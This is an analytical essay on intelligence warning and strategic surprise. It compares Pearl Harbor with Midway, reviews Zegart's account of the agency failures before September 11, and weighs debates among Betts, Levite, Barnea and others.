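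Avner Barnea of the University of Haifa replied in an INSS article in March 2025. He widened the definition of strategic surprise to include political upheavals and cited successes. By his account, the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, warned of the Shah's fall a year ahead, and Israel stocked up on oil. In the 1980s the Shin Bet, its domestic service, warned of a Jewish underground group's plan to destroy the al-Aqsa Mosque. These examples don't refute Gat, whose claim covers only attacks that open wars, but they show that agencies can sometimes detect rare and important events, as the reformist case requires.

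Barnea also argues that Israel never tried serious reform. In 1974 a commission on the 1973 war recommended an independent intelligence adviser to the prime minister. Yehoshafat Harkabi, a former head of military intelligence, held such a post for a year but resigned over a lack of resources and cooperation, and Barnea writes that nobody succeeded him. In 2004 a parliamentary committee proposed a unit in the prime minister's office to combine the agencies' assessments, but the government did not create it. Barnea admits that nobody knows whether these changes would have helped. If he is right, Israel's repeated intelligence failures are poor evidence against reform, though its attempts at reform show how hard it is to get changes adopted.

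He also recommends that officials weigh the probability of an attack against the damage it would do if they were wrong. He argues that on the night before October 7, 2023, the possible damage should have prompted an alert even if Hamas seemed deterred. The simplest form of this rule is to raise the alert whenever the probability of an attack, multiplied by the loss that an alert would prevent, exceeds the cost of the alert. If the loss is 100 times the cost, a probability above 1% is enough. This is sound advice for cheap alerts, such as waking a border garrison at dawn. But the rule lowers the threshold for an alert without helping analysts tell real threats from false ones, so a state that applied it to full mobilization would have many expensive false alarms.

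In an answer printed with the article, Gat denied concluding that surprise is nearly inevitable. But he also wrote that no reform in any country had affected the result, which comes close to saying that no reform can lower the rate of surprise, at least for attacks that an enemy decides to launch. He defended his position by treating warning as a matter of degree. In the week before the 1973 war, Israeli intelligence thought war unlikely but reported the Syrian buildup, and the army increased its tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177. On the last night, an Egyptian agent's warning led Israel to start mobilizing its reserves. Gat believes that without these steps the Golan would have fallen. Yet he lists 1973 as a plain success for the attackers, which suggests that "surprised or not" is too crude a test.

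### Grading each stage of a warning

*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) replaces the choice between success and failure with five grades, from full success through moderate success/failure to complete failure. Researchers separately grade the analysis of the threat, the communication of the warning and the receptivity of decision-makers. Full success requires leaders to receive an accurate warning in time, understand it and seriously consider acting, but it does not require them to prevent the event. A warning that deterred an attack would therefore get the same grade as one that did not, which removes part of the problem of invisible successes.

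Ikani applies the scheme to three cases:

| Case | Analysis | Communication | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 American election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, for the European Union | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

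American agencies knew by 2015 that Russian hackers had entered the Democratic National Committee's network. An FBI agent called the committee that September, and the operator transferred him to the help desk. The committee did not cooperate fully until nine months later. Before the annexation of Crimea, the European Union's consulate there reported Russian troop movements, and the foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden directly warned their colleagues, many of whom dismissed them as hawks.

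The grades were made in hindsight, and since all three events surprised somebody, the cases are still subject to the bias of studying failures. The scheme is still useful for comparing the schools. Betts would expect receptivity to get the worst grades, and Zegart would expect communication to. Communication got the worst grade in two of Ikani's cases and receptivity in the third. Ikani chose the cases to show variety, so these results can't be used to decide between the schools. Grading a large sample that included successes in the same way would be a fair test.

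Agencies could also track the accuracy of their forecasts. McClelland searched unclassified American national estimates and found few of the defined probability words they were supposed to use, such as "unlikely", and many uses of "could", which nobody can mark right or wrong. He argues that tracking accuracy can by itself improve performance. Dutch weather forecasters learned after a year that they had been forecasting events too often, and they were markedly more accurate by the end of the next. But weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and intelligence analysts often don't.

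Surprise attacks are too rare to give a reliable measure of an agency's hit rate. An agency with a true hit rate of 95% has a 60% chance of catching all of 10 threats, and one with a hit rate of 90% still has a 35% chance, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence of which rate an agency has. Researchers would have to score more common events, such as coups, missile tests and troop movements, or use the simulated tournaments that McClelland suggests. They would then have to assume that analysts who do well on these would also do well against an enemy who is hiding an attack.

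## Pearl Harbor and Midway: can warning succeed?

On December 7, 1941, Japanese carriers surprised the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. Six months later they sailed against Midway, a small American base northwest of Hawaii, and this time three American carriers were waiting for them. The United States faced the same enemy with many of the same intelligence officers, so scholars compare the two battles to find out what makes warning succeed.

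### What American officials knew in 1941

The Americans gained an excellent source in September 1940, when army codebreakers solved PURPLE, the machine cipher that protected the most secret messages of Japan's embassies. But Japan used many codes, and the Americans read some far better than others. The historian David Kahn described the state of American codebreaking on the eve of the attack in a 1991 article, republished by HistoryNet.

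| Japanese system | Used for | What the Americans could read in December 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| PURPLE | Embassies' most secret messages | Nearly everything, usually within hours |
| J codes | Other embassy and consular messages | 85–90%, after a week on average |
| JN-25b | Naval operations | 10–15% of each message |

They could therefore follow Japan's diplomats closely but could barely follow its navy. On November 5 they read a message in which Tokyo told its ambassadors in Washington to expect an "absolutely final proposal" if the current one failed. Officials could see that the negotiations were close to collapse. But Tokyo never told the ambassadors about the plan to attack Pearl Harbor.

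On November 27 the navy sent its Pacific commanders a message it called a "war warning". It expected a Japanese move within days against the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula or possibly Borneo, but did not list Hawaii. The army separately told General Walter Short, its commander in Hawaii, that hostilities were possible at any moment, but also that he should not alarm civilians and that Japan should commit the first overt act. Short prepared for sabotage by parking his planes close together, where guards could watch them. He reported to Washington that he had taken precautions against sabotage, and nobody there corrected him.

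According to an essay in E-International Relations, Rear Admiral Richmond Turner, the navy's chief of war plans, drafted a letter in January 1941 warning that a war could easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet or the base at Pearl Harbor. But by the autumn most of the evidence pointed south. Between August 1 and December 6 the Americans intercepted 59 Japanese messages about ship movements in the Philippines and only 20 about those in Hawaii. Radio analysts noticed that several Japanese carriers had gone silent, but assumed they were in home waters, as they had been when they went silent in February and July.

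Intercept stations in the United States sent Japanese messages to a navy office in Washington, which decrypted and translated them, according to *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, part of the record of an official inquiry. Hawaii, where the fleet was based, had no PURPLE machine, so commanders there depended on what Washington chose to pass on. In a prize essay on Midway, Wirtz writes that before Pearl Harbor everyone seemed to think that someone else understood the overall situation and would respond.

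Edwin Layton, the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, argued that a PURPLE machine in Hawaii would have let the commanders there predict the attack. Joseph Rochefort, who ran the codebreaking unit at Pearl Harbor, disagreed. Station HYPO's *Foot Notes* (2018) quotes his view that a machine "would not have materially altered any decisions" there. Kahn adds that the Americans in the Philippines had one and were surprised anyway. Diplomatic decrypts might have put Hawaii on better alert, but they could not have revealed the target, because the diplomats didn't know it.

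### Lost in noise, or never sent?

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) blamed the surprise on an excess of information. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* quotes her claim that the failure was "not for want of the relevant materials". In her terms, noise hid the signals. Signals are hard to pick out when people are listening for different ones, and the Americans were listening for signs of an attack in Southeast Asia.

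She also explained why the failure looks so foolish afterwards. In a later paper, which SKMurphy (2018) excerpts, she compared historians to readers who turn to the last page of a detective story and then find the clues easy to spot. They forget the noise first. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in his foreword to her book that rarely had a government been more expectant, but "we just expected wrong."

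Kahn thought her explanation was mistaken. "There were no true signals," he wrote, "no clear indications of the attack." Japan never radioed a message that named Pearl Harbor as the target, and the strike force kept radio silence as it crossed the Pacific. The best-known possible signal is an instruction to the Honolulu consulate to divide the anchorage into small areas when reporting where ships lay. Officials at the time took it as a sign of thoroughness or a way to shorten messages.

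Part of this disagreement is about the word "signal". Wohlstetter counted any evidence that pointed toward the attack, while Kahn counted only clear indications. Suppose an analyst put the chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor at 5%, and that the consulate's instruction was twice as likely if Japan was planning one as if it was not. The analyst should then have raised the estimate to about 10%. By Wohlstetter's definition this was a signal, but it would hardly have persuaded anyone to move a fleet. Five independent clues of the same strength would have raised the estimate to 63%, so it was worth having somebody combine them. But few of the clues were independent, and many pointed at least as strongly to Manila.

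The best clues may have been in Japanese naval messages that the Americans intercepted before the attack but decoded only later. Fred Parker, a retired intelligence analyst, went through these messages and found the order "Climb Mount Niitaka 1208", which gave the date of the attack by Tokyo time, and evidence of an oil tanker on the strike force's route home. He thought such messages pointed clearly to Pearl Harbor. Kahn called this hindsight too. Even if Parker was right, the Americans had failed to decode these signals rather than overlooked them among the noise.

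Kahn's argument is convincing for the weeks before the attack but weaker for the last hours. On the morning of December 7 officials in Washington read an order for Japan's ambassadors to deliver its final note at 1 p.m., which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii. The army sent Short another warning, but it arrived after the attack. At about 6:45 Hawaii time the destroyer *Ward* sank a small submarine outside the harbor. Soon after 7:00 an army radar station detected the approaching planes, but the officer on duty took them for American bombers due from California. The first bombs fell shortly before 8:00. These were signals even in Kahn's sense, and people misread them or passed them on too slowly. Acting on them would not have prevented the attack, but the defenders could have manned their guns and put some fighters in the air.

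### How the Americans learned the plan for Midway

In 1941 Washington had assigned Rochefort's unit, Station Hypo, to a little-used admirals' code that yielded almost nothing. After the attack, Washington let Hypo work on JN-25, as units there and in the Philippines were already doing. The Philippine unit later moved to Melbourne. Parker's *A Priceless Advantage* (1993), a history of the navy's codebreaking, attributes the success that followed to reorganizing and redirecting work in this way.

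The place code "AF" appeared in partly readable messages on March 4, 1942. On March 13 the codebreakers broke into the current version of JN-25, and the unit in the Philippines identified AF as Midway. The "A" put it in a group of American places in which AK was Pearl Harbor.

The plan emerged in pieces. On May 7 Hypo translated the agenda of a Japanese conference on air tactics for an amphibious assault. On May 9 Melbourne translated an order to a new carrier striking force, and a second message showed that the force would leave port on May 21. On May 12 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, still thought the target might be Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor is. By May 16 he and his superior in Washington, Admiral Ernest King, largely agreed that the Japanese would attack Midway and the Aleutian Islands off Alaska.

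Their own staffs in Washington did not agree. A message of May 15, apparently from Turner's war plans office, predicted an offensive against Australia, New Caledonia and Fiji in mid-June. Washington's codebreaking unit thought AF was a communications label, not a place. Others suggested Samoa, Hawaii or the West Coast. At a meeting around May 20, Turner told the head of the codebreaking unit that all the centers were to assume he was right about the role of one Japanese fleet commander unless the files showed otherwise. Turner had warned about Pearl Harbor in 1941, but here he is a clear example of Betts's consumer who tries to fit intelligence to his own beliefs.

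Jasper Holmes, an analyst at Hypo, thought of a way to settle the question. He knew about Midway's water supply from his time at the University of Hawaii and knew that an undersea cable joined the island to Oahu. He proposed using the cable to order the garrison to complain by radio, in plain English, that its water equipment had broken down. The garrison did so around May 19. On May 22 Melbourne published a translation of a message in which the Japanese reported that AF had only enough water for two weeks.

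Parker found no trace of the order for the trick in Nimitz's files and wrote in 1993 that no direct evidence for it existed. He later reported in *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway* that a retired admiral, Donald Showers, had then written to say he was sitting at the next desk when Holmes made the suggestion. The NSA's *Water Shortage* (2021) says that Nimitz could not commit his limited forces on a hunch. But by Parker's chronology, Nimitz had already ordered Halsey's carriers back from the South Pacific on May 16 and told them to hurry on May 18. The trick probably did more to silence the doubters in Washington than to persuade Nimitz.

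On May 25 Hypo solved the separate cipher that the Japanese used for dates, and Rochefort could now predict attacks on the Aleutians on June 3 and on Midway on June 4. The next day Nimitz told King that his intelligence came mainly from decoded messages, but that his stations copied only 60% of the messages they might have and decoded 40% of those. That is about 24% of the traffic. On May 27, two days after Hypo solved the date cipher, the Americans lost their best source when the Japanese changed their cipher and almost all later messages became unreadable.

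Layton told Nimitz on May 27 to expect the Japanese from the northwest on the morning of June 4, on a bearing of 325 degrees and about 175 miles from Midway. That morning an American patrol plane reported many aircraft heading for the island on a bearing of 320 degrees, 150 miles out. The Japanese lost all four carriers of their striking force and the Americans lost one. The Americans knew from codebreaking where to look, but aircraft still had to find the carriers, which were keeping radio silence. Analysts did not detect the approach of the battleship force under Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the Japanese commander in chief, until after the main battle.

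### Four commanders and their warnings

Nimitz still had to decide whether to risk his carriers on the forecast. Safford's (2020) *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* describes how Rochefort put the choice to him when Washington disputed the date. If the fleet got ready for June 3 and nothing happened, "we may look silly", but the ships would have time to refuel and return to their stations. If the fleet was not ready and the Japanese came, it would be Pearl Harbor again.

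Barnea recommends weighing a false alarm against a missed threat in this way, and here the comparison favored acting early. But if the Japanese had struck elsewhere while the carriers were at Midway, nothing would have opposed them. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, told investigators in 1946 that the references to Midway had seemed "a little bit too thick" and that he had feared a trick. Nimitz reduced the danger by choosing a position from which the carriers could also protect Pearl Harbor.

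Nimitz also tested his analysts' conclusions. Wirtz writes that he and his staff made the analysts explain how they had reached them. General Delos Emmons, the army commander in Hawaii, urged Nimitz to plan for what the Japanese could do rather than what they seemed to intend. Nimitz had Captain James Steele reassess the intelligence and argue against it at every opportunity. Betts doubted the value of such devil's advocates. Steele's objections didn't change the decision, and because the forecast was right, nobody can tell whether he would have corrected a wrong one.

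Admiral Robert Theobald, who commanded the American force off Alaska, received the same kind of intelligence from the same source. He learned which Japanese ships were coming and roughly when, and later that they probably meant to land on Kiska and perhaps Attu, two of the western Aleutians. He decided that the Japanese had planted the information to lure him west, and he kept his main force 400 miles south of Kodiak. Japanese aircraft bombed Dutch Harbor on June 3, as Hypo had predicted, and troops then occupied Kiska and Attu. Even if Theobald had believed the warning, he had too few ships to be sure of stopping them.

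The Japanese had warnings too. Their analysts noticed that 72 of 180 messages from Pearl Harbor were marked urgent, and suspected an American task force was at sea. Analysts aboard Yamamoto's flagship probably detected the carrier *Yorktown* leaving port on May 30. Yamamoto passed none of this to the striking force. Parker suggests he either assumed the carriers had heard it from Tokyo or refused to break radio silence. American radio operators had also deceived the Japanese into thinking a carrier force was still in the Coral Sea, thousands of miles away.

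### Levite's comparison and Betts's reply

In *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises*, Levite (1987) used Pearl Harbor and Midway to challenge the orthodox school. He argued that its members looked back at Pearl Harbor, saw what seemed to be plenty of warning, and concluded that people had misread it, when the necessary information was missing. At Midway the Americans had much better information and acted on it, and Levite attributed the different outcome to good collection. Erik Dahl later gave equal weight to precise warning and to leaders' willingness to act on it.

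Kahn's article supports Levite on Pearl Harbor, although it is about codebreaking, not theories of surprise. If the Americans had no clear evidence of the target, Pearl Harbor poorly supports Betts's claim that leaders cause the worst failures by discounting what they hear. The orthodox school has better examples, such as Stalin in 1941.

Betts replied in "Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy", in the September 1989 issue of *International Studies Quarterly*, and Levite responded in the same issue. The obvious orthodox objection to the comparison is that Midway was a battle within a war, while Betts's theory is mainly about how wars begin, when a victim has to judge whether an enemy will attack at all. By May 1942 Americans already expected Japan to attack somewhere.

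Levite (2024) returned to the argument thirty-five years later in *How Was Israel Caught Off-Guard?*, objecting that studies of surprise still assume the victim had enough warning to anticipate the attack, without any benchmark of how much warning is normal. He added that they confuse a failure to warn with a failure to prepare. The second point fits Hawaii well. Short had no forecast of an air raid, but he knew war was near, and he did not need a decoded attack plan to park his planes apart.

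### Is a wartime battle a fair comparison?

Several things changed between December and June besides the quality of the intelligence.

| | Pearl Harbor | Midway |
|---|---|---|
| Relations with Japan | Negotiations, with war expected | At war for six months |
| Reading of the main naval code | 10–15% of each message | About 40% of messages copied |
| Japanese radio traffic about the target | No message named it as the target | Many messages about AF |
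| Responsibility for acting | Split between Washington and Hawaii | Mainly Nimitz's |
| Last great surprise | Not in recent memory | Six months earlier |

The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that the codebreakers did three or four times better. The codebreakers clearly improved, but the Japanese also gave them more to read. Yamamoto's plan involved more than 200 ships and submarines, spread from the central Pacific to the Aleutians, and he coordinated them by radio. A better American effort in 1941 could have exposed Japan's naval preparations, but not anything that Japan kept out of its messages.

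War also makes a warning easier to act on. Nimitz could move his carriers without worrying, as Short had to, about provoking Japan or alarming the public. He was also acting six months after Pearl Harbor, which every officer remembered. If safeguards weaken as memories fade, as Betts thought, they were at their strongest at Midway.

These are good reasons to doubt that a peacetime government would do as well as Nimitz, but the comparison still has some value. By late November 1941 American leaders already expected war, so the main questions were when and where, as they were before Midway. Being at war also wasn't enough to prevent surprise. Japanese aircraft caught American planes on the ground in the Philippines hours after the news from Pearl Harbor, and the Americans surprised Yamamoto's carriers at Midway.

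Comparing Nimitz with Theobald is in some ways fairer than comparing Midway with Pearl Harbor. Both men were fighting the same enemy in the same week, with intelligence from the same codebreakers, but only Nimitz believed it. Levite is probably right that the Americans could not have won at Midway as they did without better collection, but the orthodox school is right that success also depended on who received the intelligence.

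Midway proves that a government can learn an enemy's plan in time and use the knowledge to win, but Betts never claimed that warning can never work. There are only two battles to compare, and they differ in at least five ways, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from better codebreaking and how much from already being at war, the commander or Japanese carelessness. One success and one failure also cannot establish how often warning succeeds.

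Even Levite now advises governments not to count on warning. He concludes in his 2024 article that "prediction should never take the place of preparedness", which is close to what Betts told NATO's planners in 1982.

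## Zegart's argument from organizational defects before September 11

Levite challenged the orthodox school with a success. Amy Zegart challenged it with a failure, the attacks of September 11, 2001. Zegart (2005), in *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies*, argued that the agencies had not adjusted to terrorism after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, although policymakers knew of the threat and wanted reform. She expanded the article into *Spying Blind* (2007), for which she interviewed 75 current and former officials. Her argument has five premises:

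1. Officials recognized years before the attacks that al-Qaeda was a serious threat.
2. They also knew which defects in the agencies needed repair.
3. They repaired few of them.
4. The remaining defects made the CIA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) waste chances to disrupt the plot.
5. Reform failed for lasting reasons: the nature of organizations, the self-interest of officials and the fragmented structure of American government.

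Officials clearly recognized the threat. The director of the CIA named terrorism a significant danger in every annual public assessment from 1994, and in December 1998 George Tenet wrote in a memo that "we are at war" with Osama bin Laden. Zegart's other premises need more evidence.

### Twelve studies and 340 recommendations

Agency heads later listed many changes they had made. Spending on counterterrorism roughly quintupled during the 1990s, and in 1996 the CIA set up a special unit to track bin Laden. Zegart replies that an organization can change a great deal and still not change enough when its threats change, which she calls adaptation failure. On September 11, only five analysts were assigned to bin Laden, and only 6% of the FBI's staff worked on counterterrorism.

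To decide what would have been enough, Zegart needed a standard that did not depend on knowing about the attacks. She collected 12 unclassified studies of intelligence and counterterrorism published between 1991 and September 2001. Six came from high-level commissions, three came from think tanks, and three were the government's own reviews. They made 514 recommendations, of which 340 concerned intelligence. She then traced what had happened to each recommendation.

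| Result by September 11, 2001 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 35 | 10% |
| Partly implemented | 30 | 9% |
| Implemented to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

Four problems accounted for 287 of the 340 recommendations, or 84%. Of these, 106 concerned personnel and information sharing, 94 coordination among the agencies, 56 the setting of priorities, and 31 human intelligence (the use of spies). The official inquiries after the attacks criticized the same four problems.

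Zegart began with 14 studies that a congressional inquiry had listed. She dropped seven that were classified, too late or outside her subject, and added five. These 12 studies contained 559 recommendations. She removed 20 that proposed no practical step or dealt only with saving money, and 25 whose outcome she could not determine. For the rest, she consulted government documents and people who had worked on the studies or in the affected agencies. She used at least two sources for each recommendation and, when they disagreed, recorded the more favorable answer. She therefore probably didn't exaggerate how many recommendations the government ignored.

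After a disaster, a critic can nearly always find somebody who predicted it. Zegart avoided this kind of selection by counting every recommendation in the 12 studies, whether or not it later looked wise. The people who wrote the studies also did not know what would happen in 2001. Zegart (2007) made this her main defense in *9/11*, a blog post about hindsight bias. She added that the 35 adopted reforms were mostly suggestions to study a problem further, although in the book she says only that "several" were.

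The catalogue is good evidence that people knew about the defects, but weaker evidence that the agencies were unusually resistant to reform. Governments may also ignore most of what commissions recommend about schools and highways, so the 10% adoption rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. The four problems are so broad that they cover much of what anyone could recommend to an intelligence agency, which makes the 84% figure less striking. No government could have adopted all 340 recommendations, because the studies sometimes disagreed. For example, nine recommended more aggressive human intelligence and one recommended less.

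### How the agencies lost Khalid al-Mihdhar

The case of Khalid al-Mihdhar involved all three kinds of defect that Zegart blames: structure (who has the authority to do what), culture (what employees believe their job is) and incentives (what gets them promoted).

In January 2000 the CIA watched al-Qaeda members meet in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia. It photographed al-Mihdhar there and learned about his visa, along with his full name and passport number. Officers thought the meeting important enough to send regular updates to the heads of the CIA and the FBI and to the president's national security adviser.

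On January 8 al-Mihdhar flew to Bangkok with Nawaf al-Hazmi, another future hijacker, and a man known as Khallad. The flight took two hours, and the CIA's urgent messages reached Bangkok after the men had disappeared. Zegart blames the agency's structure. The CIA divided its work by territory, so its Kuala Lumpur office followed the men in Malaysia, its Bangkok office was responsible for them in Thailand, and nobody was in charge of the handoff. Days later the head of the bin Laden unit was still telling his superiors that the men were under surveillance in Kuala Lumpur.

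Al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi soon flew to the United States and settled in California. The CIA might have kept al-Mihdhar out by putting him on the State Department's watch list, but it had no regular training or procedure for doing so. During the Cold War its officers had seldom needed to keep terrorists out of the country. One employee told investigators he thought watch-listing was "not incumbent" even on the bin Laden unit. Zegart treats this as a cultural defect, because the officers were doing their job as they had always understood it.

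The CIA had two more good reasons to put the men on the watch list. In March 2000 it learned that al-Hazmi had entered the United States. In January 2001 it learned that Khallad was a key figure in the bombing of the USS *Cole*, which had killed 17 American sailors the previous October. Al-Mihdhar was abroad at the time, so listing him might have stopped him from returning.

The CIA also failed to tell the FBI what it knew. In January 2000 a CIA employee described al-Mihdhar's activities in Malaysia to two FBI employees but did not mention the visa. In June 2001 a CIA analyst showed al-Mihdhar's photograph to FBI agents who were investigating the *Cole* bombing. One of them asked why the CIA had been following him, but the analyst gave them only his name. Career incentives encouraged this caution. A senior official told Zegart that being too restrictive with secrets never ruins anyone's career.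 Ambitious officers also avoided postings to other agencies because these hurt their chances of promotion.

The FBI learned about the two men on August 23, 2001, 19 days before the attacks. The analyst who requested a search for them was so worried that she called the New York office before finishing the paperwork. Yet she marked the search "routine", the lowest priority, because the FBI put solving past crimes ahead of gathering intelligence about future ones. She, her supervisor and a legal expert also wrongly believed that they could not authorize a full criminal investigation because the tip had come from intelligence. The New York office gave the search to an agent who had just finished his first year.

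Nobody asked the San Diego office, which had an informant who knew both men. The men had been living in San Diego under their real names, and al-Hazmi was in the telephone directory. On the night of September 11, a New York agent asked the FBI's information center to search public records for al-Mihdhar and had the correct San Diego address within hours.

This case strongly supports the reformist school because some of the repairs would have been easy. Training officers to put known al-Qaeda members on a watch list does not require insight into bin Laden's plans or a solution to the conflict between sharing secrets and protecting them, which Betts considers permanent. That conflict better explains the analyst's silence in June 2001, although habit probably contributed.

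It is less certain that these repairs would have stopped the attacks. Investigators believe that al-Hazmi was the operation's second-in-command, and he met members of at least three of the four hijacking teams. Surveillance might therefore have exposed most of the plot. But al-Qaeda might have replaced him and al-Mihdhar if the United States had refused them entry, and agents can follow a suspect for months without learning what he intends.

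### Twenty-three missed opportunities

Zegart counts 11 opportunities that the CIA missed and 12 that the FBI missed.

| Agency | Number | Missed opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 | Keeping track of the three men after Malaysia |
| CIA | 3 | Putting al-Mihdhar or al-Hazmi on the watch list |
| CIA | 4 | Telling the FBI what it knew about them |
| CIA | 3 | Combining reports about the plot, including in the president's briefing of August 6, 2001 |
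| FBI | 1 | Searching seriously for al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi |
| FBI | 2 | Following up a Phoenix agent's warning about flight schools |
| FBI | 2 | Watching Zacarias Moussaoui instead of arresting him, and searching his belongings |
| FBI | 7 | Asking its offices for information or combining their leads |

Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, wrote in July 2001 that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August the Minneapolis office arrested Moussaoui, who had paid to train on a Boeing 747 simulator although he had no pilot's license. By the end of that month the New York office was looking for al-Mihdhar. The FBI had 56 largely independent field offices, and the agents on these three cases did not know about one another's work.

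The briefing of August 6 bears directly on Betts's claim that leaders cause the worst failures by discounting what they hear. Even a more attentive president would have received a poor account of what his agencies knew, although the briefing's title, "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US", can make it look like a good warning that he ignored. Zegart found that 82% of its words concerned events from 1993 to 1999. It did not mention al-Mihdhar's visa or al-Hazmi's arrival. It also gave the impression that the FBI had the domestic threat under control by citing about 70 full investigations, a number that officials later admitted was inflated.

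A former FBI counterterrorism chief said that the warnings before September 11 were red flags in an ocean of red flags, which is the same explanation Wohlstetter gave for Pearl Harbor. Zegart answers that the signal "was found and then lost." In her account, the CIA had already picked al-Mihdhar and his companions out of the noise when it put the Malaysia meeting under surveillance.

Her reply is convincing for al-Mihdhar, but she also argues that an agency that missed all 11 of its opportunities must have something fundamentally wrong with it. Studying only failures weakens that inference, because she found the opportunities by working backward from an attack that succeeded. Her catalogue of reforms doesn't rely on hindsight in this way. Eight of the 11 opportunities also concern the same three men, so they are not independent tests of the agency.

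One possible objection to Zegart's emphasis on organizations is that the government went on alert in late 1999 but did not do so again in 2001. Richard Clarke, then the White House counterterrorism chief, credited daily meetings of senior officials with forcing information out of the agencies. Zegart points out that the crucial arrest was the work of Diana Dean, a customs inspector in Washington State. On December 14, 1999, Dean stopped a fidgety driver carrying explosives for an attack on Los Angeles airport. Her service was not on heightened alert, and she credited her training and experience. Still, Clarke wrote that the arrest led officials to suspected cells in Montreal, Boston and New York, and White House pressure may have mattered more then.

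### Why the defects survived

Zegart's explanation of why such widely known defects went unrepaired begins with the nature of organizations. Their leaders work with limited information, specialists in one part don't see what another part is doing, and routines become harder to change with age. Businesses have these problems too, but new firms replace the ones that fail. The Census Bureau tracked 5.5 million American businesses in 1990, and 31% of them had closed four years later. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman, by contrast, found that 85% of the government agencies in his 1923 sample still existed fifty years later.

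Self-interest kept politicians and officials from imposing reform. A president wins few votes by changing the CIA's personnel system, and he risks a quarrel with the Defense Department if he tries to reorganize intelligence. Other agencies did not want to give up their independence to the director of central intelligence, who headed the CIA and was supposed to coordinate them all but controlled less than 20% of the intelligence budget. When Tenet ordered officers to serve in another agency before promotion to senior posts, every agency ignored him, including the CIA.

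The fragmented structure of American government gave opponents many chances to block a bill. Major bills to reorganize intelligence failed in 1992 and 1996 after opposition from the Defense Department and its allies on the congressional armed services committees. At least six committees shared oversight of the FBI, and each tended to assume that another was watching the bureau's counterterrorism work. Congress adopted none of the recommendations for reforming itself.

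These explanations bring Zegart's position close to Betts's. If the causes of the defects are permanent, the defects will persist even though people could repair them in principle. Zegart writes that adaptation "is not impossible, but it is close." A government that accepted this would have nearly as much reason to prepare for surprise as one that accepted all five of Betts's premises.

Betts and Zegart still disagree about where the limit lies. Betts finds it mainly in ambiguous evidence and human judgment, which no president can change, while Zegart finds it in politics, where a president willing to fight the Pentagon might win. Betts expects governments to adopt safeguards after a disaster and then let them decay, whereas Zegart expects them to avoid the most important reforms even after a disaster and to choose changes that require little sacrifice from powerful agencies.

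Zegart's three causes are always present, so they can't explain why some reforms pass and others fail. In 1999 she planned to compare agencies that had adapted well to the end of the Cold War with agencies that had adapted badly, but the officials she asked told her that none had done particularly well. She therefore had no successful agency to help her show which cause mattered most. The navy's codebreaking units reorganized within months of Pearl Harbor, so agencies can sometimes adapt quickly, at least during a war.

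### Bad advice, good warning and other objections

One objection to Zegart's use of commission reports is that some of their advice was bad, and an agency that ignores bad advice has not failed to adapt. Rovner, Long and Zegart (2006) debated the value of reform in "How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?", a correspondence in *International Security*. In the book, Zegart concedes that some of the recommendations now look shortsighted. She counted them all because choosing the good ones herself would have reintroduced hindsight. That is reasonable, but it means that the lack of action on the 268 recommendations was not always a mistake.

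Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, argues that the agencies did give strategic warning and that reorganization does little. Zegart's own evidence supports him on warning, since she relies on Tenet's public testimony to show that officials knew of the threat. To that extent September 11 was also a policy failure. But even after giving strategic warning, the CIA still had a duty to pass on a terrorist's visa details. Zegart also criticizes the quality of the warning. The CIA wrote hundreds of analyses of bin Laden and al-Qaeda between 1998 and 2001, but none assessed the scale of the threat to the United States. Erik Dahl puts more weight on the lack of precise tactical warning.

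It is harder to choose between Pillar and Zegart on reorganization. Zegart agrees with Pillar that the reorganization after September 11 achieved little, but she blames the politicians who weakened it. The failure of a weak reform doesn't show whether a stronger one would have succeeded.

### The reforms of 2004

The government's first attempts at reform after the attacks fit Zegart's account well. In November 2001 Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, recommended moving three large intelligence agencies from the Pentagon to the director of central intelligence. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, opposed the plan, and it quickly failed.

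In 2004 the September 11 Commission and families of the victims campaigned for a stronger law. Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act that December. It created a Director of National Intelligence to lead all the agencies and a National Counterterrorism Center to combine their reports on terrorism. But the Pentagon's opposition led lawmakers to weaken the new director's powers over budgets and staff. Within months Rumsfeld issued a directive that required the Pentagon's agreement before the director could transfer anyone from a defense intelligence agency.

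Zegart judged in May 2007 that the worst deficiencies remained. By January of that year the first director, John Negroponte, had a staff of 1,500, and one official told her that the post was just another layer on top of 16 organizations. The Counterterrorism Center was the best result of the reforms, because analysts from different agencies now wrote joint reports in the same room. But each analyst needed more than half a dozen computers to reach nearly thirty separate networks. The FBI had doubled its number of analysts, but in a 2005 survey they reported spending only half their time on analysis, and their other duties included answering telephones and collecting the trash.

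Her verdict came less than three years after the law, little time to change decades-old habits. The FBI had only just begun to judge the heads of its field offices by how well they understood local threats, rather than by their individual cases. But the complaint about an extra layer lasted. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* reports that Tulsi Gabbard, who became director in 2025, and some lawmakers thought the office had added to the bureaucracy it was partly meant to reduce. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said it had "grown far beyond its original mandate."

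### The cuts since 2025

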